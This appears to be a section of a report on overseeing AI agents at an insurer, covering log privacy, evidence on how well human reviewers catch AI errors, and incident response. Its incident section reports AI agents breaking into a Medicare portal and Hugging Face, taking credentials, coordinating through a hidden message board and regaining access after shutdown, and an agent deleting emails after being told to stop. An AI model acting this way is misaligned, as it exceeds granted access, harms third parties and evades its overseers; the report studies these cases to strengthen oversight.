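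Even when names are removed from a log, an outsider may be able to identify the user from timestamps and details of the agent's activity, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A log that holds only weekly totals poses little risk to privacy, but investigators cannot use it to find out why the agent paid the wrong garage.

The insurer can reduce the risk and keep most of the benefit. The log can point to a medical report in the claims system instead of holding a copy. It can replace each account number with a consistent code, so that software can still detect the same account in four customers' proposals. A few investigators could have permission to look up the real number, with each lookup recorded. The insurer might delete full inputs after ninety days unless a customer has complained or a checker has found an error.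 This will make some later disputes harder to resolve, and managers should openly accept that when they choose the period.

Invented cases can replace customers' files in testing. MagicSchool's test sets, for example, contained no real student conversations. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that invented cases may underrepresent disputed or culturally specific problems, so the insurer would still need some real claims in its samples.

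Stead needs a log of how many seconds each approver spends on a proposal because it can show that the workload is too high, but a manager could also use it to rank approvers by speed. The insurer should tell staff what it records, report times by team, and examine one person's record only when investigating a particular error and with the risk officer's agreement. Goodhart's law, which workshop participants mentioned, is a practical reason for restraint: a measure tends to stop being informative once people face pressure to improve it. If managers start rewarding longer checks, some approvers will leave a proposal open while they do something else.

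The insurer may be unable to monitor some things. Searching employees' own phones for shadow AI would be a serious intrusion. Comparing appeals between ethnic groups would require ethnicity data that the insurer probably doesn't hold and may have no lawful basis to collect. It could use data it already has to compare age bands or postcodes instead, but some unfair patterns would remain hidden.

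## Human review of AI outputs and actions

Weekly samples and alerts mostly catch a wrong payment after the money has gone. An approver can stop it beforehand, so the insurer's safety depends a good deal on what that person notices in about half a minute. Experiments suggest that reviewers often notice less than their employers assume, and that how much they notice depends heavily on what they review, how often and for how long.

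### Four forms of review

A person can review an AI system's work before every action, before selected actions, while the system runs, or afterwards. The right choice depends on how fast the system acts, how much it does, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

| Form of review | Speed | Volume | Reversibility | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The action can wait | Low | Hard to undo | Changes of bank details |
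| Review of selected actions | The selected actions can wait | High | Mixed | Refunds close to the €500 limit |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | Fast, with many linked steps | A few tasks at a time | Harm builds up gradually, or early steps can be reversed | The agent working through a backlog of post |
| Review afterwards | Too fast for a person to keep up | Very high | Easy to undo | Small refunds to the card the customer used |

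Requiring approval before each action gives the most control in principle, because nothing happens until somebody agrees, but it also takes the most attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a design for software built around AI agents, warns that people review requests less well when they come too often or under time pressure.

When people review only selected actions, they can give more attention to the cases that need it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform where AI agents help scientists run large computations. The agent can read logs and edit files inside the user's own project without asking. It must ask before it submits a computation or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because writing there could change its own permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for organisations.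 Fixed rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible or new, that reach outside the organisation, or about which the system has low confidence.

Supervision suits an agent whose work consists of many small steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models. Experienced users of the coding agent tended to let it work without approving each step, but they interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. Some may have stopped approving each step for reasons other than greater trust. Anthropic notes that the product originally asked for approval of every action, so some users may just have been adjusting a setting they disliked (study text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*,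 2026).

A supervisor also sees things that a reviewer of finished work does not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. The insurer's agent might prepare a correct refund after opening forty unrelated files, and an approver would see nothing wrong with the refund.

People must be able to stop an agent even when it ignores their instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop. The insurer's stop button should therefore cut off the agent's account rather than send it a message.

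Review afterwards gives the weakest protection for any single payment, but the reviewer has time and often knows how the case turned out. A complaint or a returned payment may immediately show what an approver could only have guessed. The insurer will probably need all four forms of review, because its one payment agent alone does work that fits every row of the table.

### How often reviewers catch errors

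The best summary of the older research is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that researchers can compare results from different tests.

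People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower (0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better using only the stronger of the two.

The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment covered by Vaccaro and colleagues found both patterns using the same design and an equally accurate AI system. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55%,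 and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI's answer, though the experiment did not test this directly.

This is a problem for human review because organisations tend to buy AI for tasks it does well. If the claims assistant becomes more accurate than the handlers, their corrections may do more harm than good. The finding doesn't settle whether handlers should keep reviewing its work, though. These experiments mostly measured average performance, whereas an insurer may accept a few unnecessary corrections in return for catching one ruinous payment. They also ended before AI agents were in wide use, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their results suggested a benefit but were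 too few to establish one.

#### Medical trials

Newer trials, many in medicine, have found much the same pattern with better models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) that compared conventional resources with two arrangements, in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both AI arrangements improved diagnosis, but doctors working with AI again did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

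Such trials show whether AI helps overall. Researchers can plant errors to find out what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, with 20 hours of AI training each, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

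The physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Every physician had taken the training, which did not prevent the loss, but the trial can't show whether it reduced it. The trial was also small and had no group working without AI.

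A larger set of observations looks more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is 0.2% of all observations, but the figure that matters for oversight is 10%, the share of observations with a wrong prediction that met the definition. The model's developers ran the trial, and their strict definition may leave out cases in which a pathologist would have been wrong anyway. Even so, the result is evidence that specialists who can see the original slide can resist most of a model's mistakes.

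#### Experiments with agents

Checking an agent's work may be harder than checking a diagnosis because there is more to inspect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked where 36 participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt while completing programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any warning. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these silent defects. Many had run general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

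*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the record of an agent's steps. With the usual long display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An insurer that judged a new approval screen by how much its staff liked it could easily choose one that does little to improve their accuracy.

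Yan's study most closely resembles the insurer's approval queue. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task. One group approved every action. A second relied on a model to review actions. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

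The group with standing rules let through 148 excessive actions. Its 140 rules, at four per person, imply 35 people and 245 excessive actions, so about 60% went through. People who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so they let through roughly 40%. Automated review let through about 46%, but the difference from individual approval is small relative to the study's margins of error. Some participants may have liked the extra actions, as a customer might welcome an unrequested hotel upgrade, so not every approval was necessarily an oversight failure. This explanation applies less at the insurer, because an approver there should not accept a refund that nobody requested.

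#### Approvals in daily use

In normal use, people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code accept 97% of its requests for permission. These users may be careless, but a high approval rate alone is little evidence of that. If five of the insurer's 1,000 daily proposals are harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99.5% of them.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, but they evidently do object when they have a whole course of action to judge. When the insurer's agent is about to process 300 flood claims, an approver could review the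 plan for the batch as well as some of the individual payments.

Most of the evidence does not yet come from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that oversight research consists largely of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, or of frameworks and theory with no data. Anthropic's field data come from real work but concern programmers, and the company sells the automated alternative to human review. The catch rates in these studies are therefore unsuitable for a payments risk assessment, but the studies do make it unreasonable to assume, without measuring, that a trained approver catches nearly everything.

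### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer may miss an AI system's mistake because they trust the system too much, are tired, lack the skill to recognise the mistake, or have too little time. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, more training won't help a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of requests in a morning.

#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output uncritically. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. A person may follow wrong advice, as when a claims handler underpays a claim because the system gave it a low score, or may miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, recommends measuring the first kind by counting the cases in which someone changes a right answer to match the system's wrong one,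 which separates bias from ordinary mistakes.

The simplest remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. This approach suits the claims assistant, because a handler can write down a rough figure before opening the score. It works less well for the payment agent, because the approver's job is to review the agent's proposal, though the approver could read the customer's request first and say what change it calls for.

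Another remedy is to warn reviewers about particular cases. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small. Because they received both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. AI models also share errors, so a wrong answer could get a green light, which might make physicians more likely to accept it.

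Explanations are a more popular remedy but have a poorer record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the damage done by biased recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can even increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. For a change of bank details, the approver can check the answer in seconds if the customer's letter is shown beside the old and new account numbers. A paragraph in which the agent explains why the change is legitimate adds reading but doesn't help the approver check it.

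#### Fatigue

Even an approver who distrusts an agent can start clicking through its proposals within a couple of hours, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. At 30 seconds per proposal, the insurer's approver would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes.

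Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot sustain their vigilance. A supervisor who watches an agent's activity all afternoon will probably miss the moment when they need to intervene. It is better for software to alert the supervisor when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs, as *Agent-Native Applications* proposes.

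Asking people for approval less often, to reduce approval fatigue, can weaken oversight. In Yan's study, standing rules cut the average number of requests per person from 18.0 to 10.9, but more excessive actions went through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the difficult decisions still came back to them, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions went ahead because somebody approved them. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

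Passing routine requests to an automated monitor may work better. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users were not randomly assigned to the two methods, and an AI model graded the harm, so the monitor may account for only part of the difference. A sensible trial for the insurer would be to release the safest refunds by fixed rules, rotate approvers every hour or so, and check whether they catch more problems in the remaining refunds.

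#### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to do the work they are checking, and using AI can weaken that ability. Gaube and colleagues point to reduced practice and missing feedback as causes, even in safety-critical work. They cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of the risk that endoscopists lose skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of its findings. Research on office work cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests why people may not notice the loss. People who received fluent help from an AI model felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

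A claims handler who has relied on the assistant for three years may no longer know what a burst pipe ought to cost. New recruits are a bigger worry because they may never learn. The remedy is regular practice without the AI. Each handler could assess ten claims a week unaided, using the same claims the insurer needs for its monitoring sample, so this would add little work. Approvers could prepare some payment changes by hand, which would also keep the insurer's fallback usable. Gaube and colleagues recommend deliberate investment in maintaining skills, but they offer no trial showing how much practice is enough. The insurer would have to check whether handlers' unaided assessments get worse from year to year.

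#### Lack of time

Some reviewers are alert, skilled and suspicious but have too many cases. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, as saying, "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule". *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. But even without that bias, a person who needs two minutes to compare a claim with its documents cannot do it in 30 seconds.

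*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue grows too long. The recommendation is untested, but it has the advantage of slowing the agents when reviewers fall behind, whereas most workplaces would rush the reviewers. If the insurer cannot hire more approvers, it has to decide which proposals they should spend their time on.

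### Dividing the time between 1,000 proposals

Suppose that 5 of the payment agent's 1,000 daily proposals are harmful. An approver who spends 30 seconds on each proposal needs 8.3 hours without breaks, slightly more than a working day. If the approver catches 80% of the harmful proposals, one gets through each day, but three get through if tiredness lowers the catch rate to 40%.

The insurer could instead use the same 8.3 hours to give five minutes to each of the 100 riskiest proposals. If those 100 contain 90% of the harmful proposals, the approver sees 4.5 of the 5 harmful proposals on an average day. At a catch rate of 95%, the approver stops about 4.3 and about 0.7 get through, including the 0.5 that the approver never sees.

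| How the approver spends 8.3 hours | Harmful proposals seen | Share of those caught | Missed each day | Missed each quarter (63 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on all 1,000, while alert | 5 | 80% | 1.0 | 63 |
| 30 seconds on all 1,000, while tired | 5 | 40% | 3.0 | 189 |
| 5 minutes on the riskiest 100, if they contain 90% of the harm | 4.5 | 95% | 0.7 | 46 |
| 5 minutes on the riskiest 100, if they contain 70% of the harm | 3.5 | 95% | 1.7 | 106 |
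| 5 minutes on 100 chosen at random | 0.5 | 95% | 4.5 | 285 |

Selective review is only as good as the ranking. Let *r* be the share of harmful proposals that the ranking puts in the top 100. The approver then catches 0.95 × *r* of all the harmful proposals, and this exceeds 80% only if

*r* > 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84

So the ranking has to capture more than about 84% of the harmful proposals to beat an alert approver who reviews everything. It needs to capture only about 42% to beat a tired approver who catches 40%. The case for selective review therefore depends on how well the present arrangement works as much as on the quality of the ranking.

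The insurer can test its ranking on past cases. If it knows of 50 harmful proposals from the last year and the ranking would have put 45 of them in the top 100, it would estimate that the ranking catches 90%. With so few cases, however, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, a range that includes the break-even point. The insurer would need well over a hundred cases to be reasonably sure. The known cases are also only those that somebody discovered, and a ranking built around them may miss the rest.

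The assumption that five minutes of careful review catches 95% of harmful proposals is also weak. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than twelve minutes per case, and planted errors still made them less accurate. If the true figure is only 80%, selective review cannot do better than the alert approver, even with a perfect ranking. Reviewers need a specific use for the extra minutes, such as phoning the customer about a change of bank details, which gives much better evidence than a longer look at the screen.

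An attacker who learns what puts a proposal in the top 100 will try to keep theirs out. The insurer should keep the daily refund limit, let its event-based rules pull suspicious proposals into the queue, and add a few of the other 900 at random. The payment system should release the rest by fixed rules, so that the agent never approves its own work. Even with these safeguards, this would be a new way of operating, so Peter Lowe, as accountable executive, must authorise it. Karen Stead would answer for the ranking, since no approver will have seen the payments it leaves out of the queue.

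Even the best result in the table is far from meeting the board's limit of ten wrong payments a quarter. If every missed proposal became a wrong payment, the insurer could miss only about one harmful proposal every six working days, so it would have to catch nearly 97% of them. A perfect ranking with a 95% catch rate would still let through about 16 a quarter. Reviewers can't make up the difference, so to stay within the limit with the 90% ranking, the insurer would have to reduce harmful proposals from five a day to about one by improving the agent or narrowing its work.

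### Whether a requirement for review does harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green argues that a reviewer who misses most errors might be worse than no reviewer. He argues that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. Requiring human review then lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm that it could not otherwise defend, and when the review fails, the blame shifts from the agency and its supplier to the reviewer.

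The insurer could make the same mistake without any legal pressure. Its board would probably refuse to let software of unknown reliability move customers' money, but the proposal sounds prudent once it includes a human approver. An approver who catches 40% of harmful payments still lets most of them through, so the agent is not nearly as safe as the board believes.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review that case. A private insurer has no direct equivalent of public review, but its board and regulator could ask for the same evidence.

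Gaube and colleagues accept much of this and cite Green when they warn of an illusion of control. But they attribute failure to conditions that an organisation can often change. They argue that oversight can work if the interface, workflow and training fit the task and the overseer has the authority and resources to intervene, but that it becomes symbolic when those conditions are missing.

The experiments provide some support for both sides. The traffic-light trial supports Gaube and colleagues, since a change in design improved physicians' judgement when the AI was sometimes wrong. So does the bird experiment, in which people who were good at the task and the AI did better together than either did alone. Other results support Green. Physicians were still susceptible to planted errors after 20 hours of training, and a carefully designed interface raised confidence without raising accuracy.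 Authority is the least tested of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set. None of these experiments varied whether reviewers could stop a system without being penalised at work.

The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Under a typical oversight requirement, a company appoints a reviewer and critics have to show that the reviewer is ineffective. Green would require the company to show beforehand that the reviewer is effective. His rule is stricter, but it is practical for a system that moves money, because the insurer can plant errors and measure how many its approvers catch before the agent goes live. If they catch 40%, and better screens, shorter shifts and more time don't raise that figure enough, the insurer should stop the agent from handling bank details and limit it to small refunds that staff can reverse.

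## Responding to AI incidents and recovering from them

Even a good approver will let some harmful payments through, so the insurer needs a plan for when it discovers one. The usual response to a computer incident has six steps: recognise it, contain it, preserve the evidence, notify the people who need to know, restore the service, and learn from what happened. AI complicates every step. For example, an agent may have passed on its credentials, its supplier may have replaced the model since the failure, and repeating a request may not reproduce the mistake. Organisations lost time at several of these steps in three incidents during 2026.

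### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked an agent to research government spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. Between 4 and 5 am Sydney time on 19 June (18 June in the US, the date most accounts give), the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

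OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. Its first warning reached Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. That was about 83 days after 18 June, or 84 if the time difference between America and Australia is ignored. OpenAI had known about the incident for at least four weeks by then. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

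Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, then took more than five days to act. Its security team found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the mailbox. The team began investigating the claim on Monday 14 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

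The email was also unreliable. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. By the end of the month, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, and had written files to the server (IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026)). OpenAI has consistently said it found no access to patients' records.

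The first account of what happened at three other Australian bodies also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, initially described the agents' activity there as "entirely normal" use of public information. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key at the Victorian health department, though it is unclear whether they should have been able to read the data. It also disclosed that agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An organisation that receives a warning like OpenAI's should therefore treat it as provisional and, without waiting for proof that the agent took any credentials, change all those it could have reached.

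OpenAI's executives have since drawn slightly different lessons about when to disclose incidents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). Nine days later, another executive promised that OpenAI would contact affected organisations immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something", but gave no deadline (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). Kwon's rule is safer, because waiting for confidence can easily delay a warning by four weeks.

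### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was looking through its old test runs because of a more serious incident in July. The fullest account is OpenAI's own technical report, in which the company admits that it missed several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

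On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store. They took it offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. The people leading the response did not realise that agents had been helping one another through a message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

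Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

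A new alert about its own systems on 19 July led OpenAI to the truth. The alert came at 12.03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's servers.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI thus made the connection four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and announced it on 21 July. Neither company could have established the link so firmly from its own logs. If the companies had compared server names on 17 July, they might have found it sooner.

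OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It acknowledges that it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident would be. An earlier alert might not have helped anyway, since staff had responded to an alert on 27 June by letting the test continue.

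### Bad advice at Meta

An AI agent can cause a security incident by giving wrong advice. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted a reply without permission. The first engineer followed its advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, but said that no one had mishandled user data. The technology news site The Information broke the story and Meta confirmed it, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

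A person had made the damaging change, so revoking the agent's credentials would have achieved nothing. Meta had to correct the permissions instead. A Meta spokesperson said that more checking by the engineer would have prevented the incident (The News International's *AI gone wrong?*). That is probably right, but the experiments on human review give little reason to rely on such checking.

### The six steps at the insurer

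Suppose that at 10.40 on a Tuesday, an approver at the insurer pauses the payment agent's queue because proposals for four unrelated customers all contain the same new account number. The supplier updated the model on Sunday night. Nobody yet knows whether the cause is the update, an attack or a clerical error.

#### Recognise

The insurer should open an incident whenever the agent does something outside its permitted uses, even if somebody can explain it. OpenAI's staff had a correct explanation for the alert on 27 June, and it reassured them too much. Staff should initially rate the incident by what the agent could reach, then lower the rating if the evidence allows. They should also record on the incident form whether anyone acted on an AI system's advice. Otherwise they will record a case like Meta's as human error, and the tool will give the next person the same advice.

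Some warnings will come from outside. The insurer should publish a security contact and have someone check it every day, including weekends.

#### Contain

Pausing the queue prevents new approvals, but the agent can still read customer files. The security team should disable its account, end its open sessions and replace every password or key it could have read, including those for other systems. The team should also look for accounts the agent has created. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. OpenAI had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running on 29 July. The insurer should therefore ask its supplier whether any test or backup copy of the agent holds working credentials.

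Meanwhile, Karen Stead's payments team should ask the bank to stop or recall any suspicious payments. If the claims assistant were at fault, the insurer would remove the scores from handlers' screens and flag the claims that handlers had recently settled using them, because there would be no powerful account to revoke.

#### Preserve evidence

Disabling the agent's account is better than deleting it, because deletion may destroy the record of what the agent did. The agent's log should already show its actions and the model's version. Investigators also need the model's settings, the agent's instructions, and the limits and permissions as they were at the time of the incident, since someone may have changed them afterwards. Much of this belongs to the supplier, so the insurer should ask the supplier in writing that same day to keep its logs and a working copy of the model version.

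Investigators will want to reproduce the failure, and should do so in a test copy without access to real accounts. A few runs without a failure are weak evidence that the agent is working properly, because a fault that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 54% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts. A hidden instruction in a customer's letter is strong evidence of an attack, whether or not the model follows it again.

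#### Notify

The insurer should contact named people by phone as well as email. In the first message, it should state what it knows, what it doesn't know and when it will send an update. "We have not yet checked whether the agent read passwords" is more useful than "we have found no evidence that it did", which could describe either a thorough search or none at all. The insurer should also tell the supplier early, because the supplier's other customers may have the same fault.

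#### Restore

By 10.40 on Tuesday, the agent has prepared about 1,330 proposals since the update. Staff need to use the logs of the payment system and customer database, rather than the agent's own summary, to find out which of these led to changes. Restoring the whole database from Sunday's backup would also erase two days of other people's legitimate work. It is safer to reverse the agent's changes one by one and to phone each customer whose bank details it altered.

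The agent can then return in stages, with new credentials, starting with small refunds. OpenAI's experience on 7 and 8 July shows why it is risky to restart as soon as the known weakness is fixed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model also regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Before Peter Lowe, the accountable executive, allows a restart, he should ask what else the agent could still use and who has checked for anything it left behind.

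#### Learn

A review within two weeks should establish why each safeguard failed to stop the problem. The team can check why its rule for repeated account numbers didn't raise an alert before an approver noticed the problem, and add the four proposals to the fixed set of cases it uses to test updates.

OpenAI plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, and to build a system that ends a test automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert quickly. The insurer could copy the automatic shutdown by having the payment system suspend the agent if nobody answers an alert within ten minutes. Australia's government asked for the portal's data to move to a newer platform and ordered departments to review their outdated systems (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026)). Both steps are sensible whatever OpenAI does, because a human attacker could have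 broken into the same portal.

### Which incidents the law requires organisations to report

Most reporting duties depend on the harm, and it makes little difference whether AI caused it. These are the main rules now in force for organisations like those in the earlier examples.

| Rule | What to report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority; also the people affected, if the risk to them is high | Authority: 72 hours after becoming aware. People affected: without undue delay |
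| DORA, EU | A major technology incident at a bank, insurer or other financial firm | The firm's financial regulator | First notice: 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware. Update: 72 hours after the first notice. Final report: a month after the update |
| NIS2, EU | A significant incident in sectors such as energy and health | The national cyber response team or authority | Early warning: 24 hours. Fuller notice: 72 hours. Final report: a month after the fuller notice |
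| Prudential Standard CPS 234, Australia | A security incident that has a material effect on a financial firm or its customers, or could have | APRA | 72 hours after becoming aware |

The UK has its own version of the GDPR with the same 72-hour limit. Under both versions, an organisation can send its first report without all the details and supply the rest in stages.

If the insurer is in the EU and finds at 10.40 on Tuesday that fraudsters have obtained customers' bank details, it must file its data protection report by 10.40 on Friday. If it classifies the incident as major at 14.00, it must notify the financial regulator by 18.00 the same day. The person who classifies incidents therefore needs a deputy, and both need to know the criteria by heart or have them on paper.

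Some AI failures fall outside all of these rules. If the claims assistant underpaid one group of customers for six months without a security breach, none of the four would clearly apply, although discrimination or insurance law might. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Since August 2025, the Act has also required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

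Australia had no specific duty requiring OpenAI to report the Medicare incident sooner, and it still has none. On 10 November 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into AI-related cyber risks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommended only that officials consider time limits for reporting, and set neither a rule nor a start date. Some other coverage describes mandatory reporting as settled. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

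### Less time to patch and contain

Attackers who use AI leave defenders less time for all six steps. In a joint statement on 15 May 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury warned that the most advanced models are already better at cyber work than a skilled practitioner, as well as faster and cheaper. They want firms to fix more weaknesses, and faster, and to contain and recover from attacks quickly. The statement sets no new expectations, so a British insurer should read it as a guide to how the authorities will apply the existing ones.

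The time defenders have lost is harder to measure. An Australian government advisory describes attack times shrinking from days to hours (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). Such an average depends heavily on which flaws it includes, because attackers never exploit most of them. In the better-documented Hugging Face attack, the agents first extracted internal data at 04.38 UTC on a Saturday and had a key to the company's private network by 20.18.

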